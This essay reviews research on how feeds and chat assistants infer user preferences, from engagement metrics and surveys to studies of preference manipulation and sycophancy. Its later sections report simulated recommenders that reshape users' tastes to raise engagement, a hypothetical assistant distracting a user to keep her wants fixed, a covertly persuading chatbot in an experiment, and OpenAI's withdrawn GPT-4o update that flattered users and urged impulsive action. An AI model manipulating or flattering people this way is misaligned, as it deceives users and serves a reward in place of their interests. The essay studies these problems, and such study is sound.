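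Counting return visits can also undervalue a service that solves someone's problem. A two-minute video that teaches Joan to fix her bicycle brake gives her no reason to come back. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* mentions Hinge, a dating app that advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". If Hinge ranked matches by how often people returned to the app, it would favour matches that didn't work out.

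Despite these flaws, tracking return visits sometimes reveals mistakes that engagement would hide. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. Even a company interested only in profit would have wanted to know this, which supports the view that platforms misread their users. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than a business quarter, so many wouldn't find out.

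However, several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spend less time on the platform and come back less often. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably cite these results, although they compare engagement-based ranking only with a fairly crude alternative.

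### Rare actions as anchors

A user who presses a button to see less of something tells the platform more than one who scrolls past. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied the notifications in which Twitter recommended tweets, each of which had a "See less often" option. They treated pressing it as an "anchor", an action whose meaning they assumed, and used it to interpret everything else people did with the notifications. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

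A simplified example with invented rates shows how this helps. Suppose users press "See less often" on 1% of the notifications they don't value and never on the others. If they press it on 0.35% of the notifications they click, then 35% of those were unwanted. If they press it on 0.07% of the notifications they reply to, then 7% of those were unwanted. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click, and no engineer had to choose the weights. The platform can rank items by the probability that the user values them, instead of using a weighted sum like X's.

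The real estimates, from three days of Twitter data, were also about 65% for a click and 93% for a reply, along with 77% for watching a video and 95% for lingering for more than 12 seconds. The simple calculation had treated almost every action as a sign that the notification was worthless, because people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. To get plausible results, the researchers had to allow for this and assume that notifications sent at random had no value and that users valued half of those the algorithm chose.

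Milli, Belli and Hardt checked whether the order of the actions made sense, but not whether the estimates matched what users said in surveys. The figure for replies looks too high, given the evidence from X that people often reply to argue. Someone enjoying an argument with a stranger has no reason to press "See less often", so the method counts the argument as valued. It would also miss the clips that Joan watches to the end and regrets at half past eleven, because the button detects annoyance much better than regret.

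Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users use the controls that affect ranking. At Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook added predictions of light negative feedback to its ranking, survey answers about whether posts were "worth your time" improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Facebook has since added a "Not Interested" button to help its Reels algorithm learn people's tastes, as Tubefilter reported in *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

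Low use of a setting partly reflects whether it is on by default. An internal Meta document quoted in a court case shows that 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

Users can also abuse controls. Some people report or block posts to limit what others see, and one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found Twitter users doing this to help themselves or a cause. Platforms have responded by capping the effect of these signals, and some have explored scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are.

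### Asking about one post at a time

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the platform randomly chooses whom to ask and which post to ask about. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey answers about individual posts to train models. As at YouTube, the models predict how people who weren't asked would answer, and the ranking formula includes those predictions.

These predictions are weak. One platform reported that they typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. If answers and predictions both follow a bell curve, the post with the best prediction out of 500 would have a true rating about 0.6 standard deviations above average.

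Meta has since reported better results for the survey-trained score in its Reels formula. A small model computes this score from the main system's predictions of behaviour. When the model identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% under the older rules. The model also identified 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered good matches, up from 45.4%. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

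Meta was therefore missing something that users wanted and that was also good for business, so it did not already know how to get the most engagement. But Meta kept the survey score because it helped the business, so the result can't show what Meta would do if a better feed lowered engagement.

The choice of question also affects what a platform learns. According to Cunningham and colleagues, "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get very different answers. People tend to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered options that ranged from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook was using its users' answers to justify a decision it already wanted to make.

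Bakhshi and colleagues tested which survey question best predicted whether viewers would come back to the platform the next day. They asked viewers in 18 countries how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and asked others whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. The question about returning was the best predictor, and using it in ranking improved both retention and engagement in a 14-day experiment. Cunningham and colleagues had known of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helps retention, but Meta's experiment now provides some.

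But people can intend to come back for things they don't think are worth their time. Average answers to the questions about returning and about worth had a correlation of 0.69 for videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, but only 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. Joan could truthfully say that she is very likely to come back for more shouting drivers, because she does so most evenings, even though this habit is what she complains about. The survey question is about her future behaviour, so an honest answer gives the platform her revealed preference again.

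Platforms also can't learn from questions about single posts that someone wants to watch fewer posts overall. Some platforms ask about a whole session or about life in general, but ranking changes rarely affect these answers enough to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effects on well-being and similar outcomes are typically less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new ranking, which aimed to promote "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. A company that used such answers to choose its ranking weights would mostly be responding to random variation.

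The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary adds that surveys are hard to design, can annoy users, and are often used to gauge general sentiment rather than to rank posts. It also says that companies often judge employees by engagement. A team that improves survey answers but reduces time spent may therefore reduce its own bonuses.

### When the best item is the wrong recommendation

Even if people rated everything honestly, a platform shouldn't always show them what they rate highest, because they may not watch it. A researcher who worked on *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

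The model in that paper gives each item two values for each person. Enrichment is what the person really gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. People choose whatever has the highest score:

choice score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

The outside option also has a score. In the model, people who rate an item afterwards use the same formula with a larger w, because they have more time to think.

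Suppose Joan's w is 0.4 when she chooses. The app can recommend a canal documentary (item A), a popular-science show with explosions (item B), or both. If she watches neither, she plays a game on her phone, which is more tempting on some evenings than on others.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: canal documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| B: popular-science show | 4 | 7 | 5.8 |
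| Phone game, ordinary evening | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Phone game, tempting evening | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

On an ordinary evening, Joan watches the documentary if the app shows her nothing else, and gets an enrichment of 8. If the app adds the science show, she picks that instead and gets 4. In most models an extra option can't hurt, because people can ignore it, but here it draws Joan away from a better one. On a tempting evening, if the app shows only the documentary, she chooses the game instead and gets 1. The science show is the only option she would choose over the game, so the app should recommend it, although it is half as enriching as the documentary.

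If Joan's w is 0.8 when she rates things, she gives the documentary 6.8 and the science show 4.6. A system that ranks by her ratings will always recommend the documentary, and one that ranks by her choices will always recommend the science show. Each recommendation is right on some evenings, but if the app can't tell which kind of evening it is, it should recommend the documentary as long as fewer than about 57% of evenings are tempting. This follows from a rule that the researchers prove is optimal when a platform knows everything except which outside option is available. At each step, the platform should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, including the enrichment from whatever the user does instead if they turn the item down.

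Sometimes the app should recommend nothing. If Joan's alternative is going to bed, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, going to bed has a choice score of 4.2. The documentary scores slightly higher, so recommending it keeps her up. A company that funds its app through advertising has little reason to show her an empty screen, even if the app can estimate these scores.

The platform can infer enrichment, which it can't observe directly, by combining people's choices with their ratings. With Joan's two weights, enrichment equals (3 × rating score − choice score)/2. For the documentary, this is (3 × 6.8 − 4.4)/2, or 8. A real platform would also have to estimate the weights and ask people how much they get out of their time elsewhere. The method fails if people rate things by what they think they ought to enjoy, because it would then count respectability as enrichment.

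So far the approach has succeeded only in simulations, which share many of the model's assumptions. Some used a sample of real film ratings, but the dataset didn't record which films people had seen recommended, so the researchers simulated those choices. However, when the platform's content was better for people than their alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, because the highly rated items didn't hold people's attention. The researchers think the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing.

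### Letting people describe the feed they want

A language model can turn a written description into a feed, so people can ask for things that no button covers. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview helps people write a better description. They asked 400 Americans to describe, in their own words, a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and what its posts should be like, and said after each answer how important that preference was. The other half wrote a second description after reading a short list of similar things to consider.

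For each description, a language model picked out and scored relevant posts from up to 20,000 on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds, without being told which feed was which.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written after an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
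| Written after reading a list | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had been interviewed liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, up from 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The interviews often brought out something obvious that people had forgotten to mention. One participant wanted news about "my community" but didn't say that this was northeast Ohio until the interviewer asked. Another had asked for sports updates and got mostly soccer, but turned out to want American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

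The study compared the interview results with people's own first attempts, not with a platform's engagement feed. It therefore shows that interviews help people describe what they want, but not that they would prefer the result to the feed they already use. Participants saw the feeds only once, and some may have recognized and favoured the one they had worked harder on. In the simulation by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, Twitter users' answers about individual tweets produced a feed with less anger, but nobody used that feed over time either.

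Nearly three in ten people preferred their first feed to the one based on the interview, often because the interview had made the new feed too narrow. One person found it "extremely repetitive". Others had asked for such specific things that the pool contained hardly any suitable posts, so the system filled the rest of the feed with poor ones.

Participants also frequently repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often construct their preferences during the conversation instead of retrieving them from memory. This may just be how careful thinking works, but it gives the interviewer's designer some influence over the answers. A company could use the suggestions to steer people toward feeds that suit its advertisers. The interview also seems to have made people fussier, since those who went through it rated even the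 posts in their first feed lower than the other participants did.

Getting people to take part could be the largest obstacle. Few people use the controls they already have. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop thought an AI assistant might help, but doubted that people who don't press buttons would write full sentences. Popowski and colleagues paid participants $11 for about 40 minutes. With no such payment, Joan, home from a shift, might well skip the interview and open the old feed.

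### Feeds that serve a social goal

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a large test of five alternative ranking algorithms on real platforms. It aimed to make feeds better for society, particularly by reducing hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and did not ask users what they wanted. A panel of experts helped select three of the algorithms through a competition, and the researchers chose the other two.

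A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Of the 9,386 people in the analysis, 2,729 kept their usual feeds. The others each got one of these algorithms:

- One moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down.
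- One replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the two parties.
- One replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- One added news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

On average, the algorithms reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

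Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The project titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, but Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The rise on X is still some evidence against the view that X shows people hostile posts because they hold attention best. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives were a relief, but the researchers say they don't know why use rose. They could change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

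People reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds (by 0.038 SD), mostly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have pushed out posts they valued. The news algorithm also had the largest estimated effect on polarization, though the experiment was too small to rank the five algorithms reliably. A feed can therefore do some good for society while giving its users a little less of what they want, so its social benefits are not evidence that it satisfies their preferences.

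Members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Users will be able to choose one of these feeds or create their own, which could show whether people keep using a feed that nobody assigned to them.

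## Whether feeds change what people want

The explanations so far treat Joan's wants as fixed, whether or not a platform identifies them correctly and serves them. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks feeds do something worse by changing what people want. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a question Zach Freitas-Groff posted on an online forum, quotes the argument from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than by showing people what they already like to click on. It can then show them items they are almost sure to click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so Russell argues that the algorithm learns to make people extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among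 the consequences.

The argument that feeds change what people want combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system rewarded for clicks would get more of them by changing people's tastes. The second is that the systems now running feeds can find and use such a strategy. The third and strongest is that they have already done so, and that people want different things as a result.

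### Why changing someone can pay

Suppose Joan clicks on 40% of the best clips a video app can find for her now. If the app showed her one angry political clip per visit for ten visits, she would click on only 10% of them, but by the end she would click on such clips 60% of the time. A system that picks each clip for its chance of an immediate click will never show her the political clips, because 10% is worse than 40%. For a system that maximizes total clicks over 100 visits, the expected total is 40 if it leaves Joan as she is and 55 if it changes her. Changing her produces more expected clicks over any period longer than 25 visits.

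*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) calls a system "myopic" if it considers only the next response. Engineers usually build far-sighted systems with reinforcement learning, which trains a program to collect as much total reward as it can over many steps. The researchers point out that some tastes are more profitable than others for reasons besides predictability. A platform may have more content for one taste than another, and a strong liking produces more clicks than a mild one. Engagement measures also don't count a change in preferences as good or bad, so a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

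A myopic system can change people too, but only as a side effect. If watching clips of shouting drivers makes Joan like them more, showing her the clip she is most likely to click tonight will gradually change her tastes, though the system isn't rewarded for that change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues want companies to estimate such changes before they launch a new recommender. They train a model on records of what people saw and what they picked. The model estimates a person's tastes at each step, and training adjusts these estimates to make the person's next choice likely, given an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers let it select some items, use the model to simulate the person's choice, add that choice to the person's history and repeat.

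The test used simulated users, because real people's tastes can't be observed. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and all the users started close together. In some regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which let the feed get more engagement from them. At each step, users moved toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, as long as they didn't lose too much by the standard of their current tastes.

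| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by the tastes they would have had anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last column uses the tastes that users developed under random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users to a region where they were easy to please, but what they chose there had no value by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this, though engagement fell by almost 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, but few companies would consider it so.

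When the researchers evaluated the systems using their forecasting method instead of the users' true tastes, the method correctly ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized, manipulative one. But it greatly overrated the manipulative system, estimating its score at 2.05 instead of the −1.09 shown in the table.

The simulation shows that the incentive exists and that a learning system can find it. It can't show how often systems manipulate their users, because the researchers deliberately chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would do so. They say nobody has measured how much this happens in practice.

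### Which version of a person to satisfy

Once a machine can change what people want, "give people what they want" no longer has a clear meaning. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out why. AI systems usually learn to maximize a reward function, a rule that gives every action a score. Here the score R also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, and the system's actions can change θ. Anyone who writes down a goal for the system therefore has to say whose scores count. Two natural choices are:

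- the person's wants at each moment: Σ R(action at time t, judged by θ at time t)
- the person's wants at the start: Σ R(action at time t, judged by θ at time 0)

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. If each round is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, the AI's total is −100 after the first round, zero after the second and positive from the third, so over three or more rounds it does best by converting him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

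Scoring everything by what Bob originally wanted would remove the reward for converting him, but it creates a different problem, which the researchers call "reward lock-in".

Suppose Joan has an assistant that plans her next 30 evenings. She now rates an evening of clips at 8 and an Italian lesson at 2. After five lessons, she would rate an Italian lesson at 10 and an evening of clips at 3.

| Plan for 30 evenings | Judged by Joan's wants at the start | Judged by her wants each evening |
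| --- | --- | --- |
| Clips every evening | 240 | 240 |
| Italian every evening | 60 | 260 |

An assistant that serves Joan's original wants will show her clips every evening. It also has a reason to stop her from changing in other ways. If her sister talks her into four Italian lessons, the assistant does best to distract her before the fifth, because once she loves Italian, she will spend her evenings on something it values at only 2. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist and recovered, an AI serving his original wants would convert him back. Asking people again every year may not help, because someone whose wants haven't changed will ask for more of the same.

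If the assistant goes by what Joan wants each evening, it teaches her Italian, as long as it is planning for more than 20 evenings. This seems much better than turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but the same reasoning led to both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem sinister or welcome if the story changes but the numbers don't. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires something other than the arithmetic.

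They compare eight possible goals for an AI and find a flaw in each. If the AI is judged by what a person ends up wanting, it can manipulate them as long as the manipulation succeeds. Judging it by what the person would have wanted without it prevents it from helping them come to want something better. A designer could instead serve one version of the person, such as who they would be after long reflection, but would have to justify that choice, and serving even those wants could change the person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but when an AI helps him become one, he comes to hate the life.

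The most cautious goal allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the AI doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing. The researchers conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, though they take some comfort in people managing to help each other without one.

### Whether today's feeds can act on the incentive

X's published formula is close to myopic, because it has no term for how a post will change the user. If every feed worked only this way, Russell's argument would be weak. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues report growing use of reinforcement learning in recommenders, including notable work by YouTube and Meta. Facebook has at least experimented with using it to decide which notifications to send.

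A company can also lengthen the horizon without changing the algorithm. If it tries several versions of a feed and keeps the one whose users are most active six months later, it is choosing partly by how each version affects people over that time. This complicates the proposal to judge feeds by whether people come back, because that goal favours any lasting change that makes a person visit more. A longer horizon does help with clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but eventually loses users' trust. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, that was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They show that lengthening the horizon removes some incentives to influence people but adds others, so no horizon is safe in general.

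Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but doubts that current ones do, because making someone more predictable is hard and the gain would probably be tiny compared with random noise and with the benefit of showing people things they already like. Freitas-Groff also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. If YouTube introduces Joan to a channel about restoring old bicycles and she watches 30 episodes, the algorithm has made her behaviour more predictable, but she may always have been someone who would enjoy that channel.

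### What happened to real users

There was little evidence when Freitas-Groff asked for it in 2021. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, had listed political radicalization among the side effects of recommenders. An update added to the essay that October conceded that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

Much of the public worry was about YouTube "rabbit holes", in which each recommendation is supposedly a little more extreme than the last. Early studies disagreed about whether these existed, and many of them collected recommendations without logging in, so they didn't record what YouTube recommends to people based on their viewing history. Later experiments captured YouTube's real recommendations and altered them before people saw them. Heavy-handed changes substantially affected what people watched but had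 only a limited effect on their policy views, across more than 130,000 altered recommendations and 31,000 interactions. Because the exposure was short, the result is stronger evidence against quick radicalization than against slow radicalization.

A larger test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change.

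Gauthier and colleagues suspected that this design could miss an effect, because everyone whose algorithm Meta switched off had already been using it, and any changes it had caused might have lasted. So in the summer of 2023 they tested the switch in both directions on X. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

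| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (could be chance) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (could be chance) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Each column compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Among those who began with the chronological feed, 25.2% of the people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The people who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% versus 33.4%).

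The likely reason for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative political activists, and some users began to follow these accounts. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who hadn't. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing much of what it had introduced. This makes the Meta experiment less reassuring, because it could only show that turning the algorithm off doesn't quickly undo any effects it had.

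Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default. Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that they respond differently to an algorithm from people who never changed the setting. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar traits don't account for the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

This is the best evidence that a feed has changed people's minds, but it doesn't fit Russell's account very well. Russell's mechanism should produce more extreme partisans, but the algorithm didn't make people more partisan or more hostile to the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deep political identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift. The experiment also didn't test whether the people who changed their opinions became easier to predict.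 Engagement went up, but that could be because the algorithm picks more engaging posts, which have nearly five times as many likes on average. A simpler explanation is that X's algorithm shows people more conservative posts, for whatever reason, and the posts persuade some of them.

Experiments on individuals would also miss some changes. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. A user with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the algorithm. If years of this have changed what the whole public wants, the treatment and control groups will have changed together, and comparing them will not reveal the change.

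Even so, the measured effects are small, including those of feeds that people designed to have an effect, such as the alternative feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which reduced polarization only slightly. A recent experiment with chatbots suggests why. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave 3,160 people one of three experiences:

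- eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot
- eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. AI's persuasive ability is therefore not the bottleneck. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), leading models changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument, and a covert persuader has to wait for the subject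 to come up.

Feeds are limited in much the same way. Joan opens the app to relax, and a political clip has a few seconds to hold her attention before she swipes it away. The comparison is imperfect because a feed, unlike the covert chatbot, can choose the subject. But it makes Russell's boldest claim less plausible for current feeds, though it leaves open what a system could do if people asked it for advice and listened to the answers.

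### Wants that change and wants that freeze

Nearly all of these experiments measured political opinions, which are a poor measure of wants in general. Many adults have held their political views for decades, and the covert chatbot was arguing against views that people already had. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that making a choice is most likely to change people's preferences when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Its example of a feed's influence is a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Feeds might therefore influence people's hobbies or taste in music more than their votes. Gauthier and colleagues' data contain slight evidence against this. X's algorithm showed people considerably more posts from entertainment accounts, but they didn't go on to follow a larger share of such accounts.

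The earlier thought experiment, in which people's wants stop developing, raises the opposite worry from Russell's. Those people are like Joan, who had 240 points' worth of clips and an assistant with no reason to let her discover Italian.

Protecting people from one of these dangers can expose them to the other. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalize a recommender for moving people away from their original tastes, but they say they don't want it to actively keep tastes static, so they also compare users with the people they would have become anyway. This comparison is easy to compute in a simulation that uses random recommendations as the baseline. For a real person, it would require knowing which friends, jobs and idle time the AI had replaced.

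Kanwal and Tran would replace alignment's goal of satisfying fixed preferences with that of governing how AI influences what people come to want, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are protected from manipulation. This at least addresses the right problem, but it leaves the system's designers to decide which changes count as growth. Infante and colleagues object to planners who correct other people's "mistakes", and their objection applies more strongly to planners who supervise what other people come to want.

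The evidence so far suggests that feeds can shift some opinions a little, mainly through the accounts people come to follow. There is almost no evidence on whether feeds keep people's wants from changing, and the experiments above would be unlikely to detect such an effect. They compare group averages, which works when a feed pushes people in a common direction, but people's wants ordinarily develop in different directions. If one person takes up Italian, another loses interest in football and a third discovers jazz, the average may barely move, and it would look much the same if none of them had changed.

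A better test would follow people for several years, with and without a personalized feed, and measure how much each person's preferences had changed. It would also count the new interests that nobody could have predicted from their history. Besbes and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect a difference, because in it maximizing engagement keeps niche items from the few people who would love them. Those people never find out what they are missing, so they would not report the loss in a survey.

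## What chat assistants trained on user approval show

People can tell a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude what they are trying to achieve, and the assistant can ask questions when it isn't sure, while a feed mostly has to infer what people want from their swipes. If feeds fail people mainly because behaviour is poor evidence of what they want, assistants should do much better. But companies train assistants partly on which replies people approve of, and approving of a reply can be as quick and thoughtless as liking a post. Assistants are therefore a test of whether the problems with feeds go away once the system understands its users.

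### How approval gets into training

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard way of improving it. Raters compare replies to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, then learns to give each reply a score that matches the raters' choices. In the usual version, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B:

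P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, the assistant writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose Joan has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant whether to send an angry message. In reply A, the assistant tells her she is right and sharpens the wording. In reply B, it asks what she hopes will happen next and suggests waiting until morning. If 70% of raters prefer A, the preference model learns to score it about 0.85 higher, and training pushes the assistant toward replies like A. The raters may be sincere, but they chose before anyone sent the message, so the score can't reflect what happened between the sisters afterwards.

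Companies could try to train on later outcomes, but Anderson and colleagues point out that regret or progress toward a goal may take weeks to appear. Companies rarely observe these outcomes and can't easily trace them to a particular reply. Immediate approval is plentiful and easy to collect, so companies end up using it as a proxy.

User approval is only one of the training signals, though. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewarding replies for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules, as well as for being liked. As in X's ranking formula, the result depends on the weights. If the other signals together put reply B ahead by 1 point and user approval puts reply A ahead by 2 points, the assistant learns to flatter Joan once approval has more than a third of the total weight.

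### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

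The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that several changes, including this one, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to support their impression, and it sided with the users. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would start to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

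OpenAI had already published rules that discouraged sycophancy, but it released a sycophantic model because people's reactions looked like evidence that the model was good. This is close to the mistake of the party host who keeps refilling the bowl of chips because guests keep eating from it. The quick reversal also suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply trying to maximize approval, though that evidence is weaker because an embarrassing product is bad for business and the account comes from OpenAI itself.

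The episode also shows that assistants have an advantage over feeds, because people can see flattery in the text and discuss it with each other. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied posts from a large ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested the assistant by giving it deliberately bad business ideas or by putting the same question to a rival. Joan has a much harder time finding out which other clips her feed might have shown her.

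### Ratings before and after the consequences

A larger body of evidence comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million of these conversations from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time.) They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people "disempowered", meaning that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

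The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*. This covers conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings in a check.

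The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might for example confirm a delusion, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

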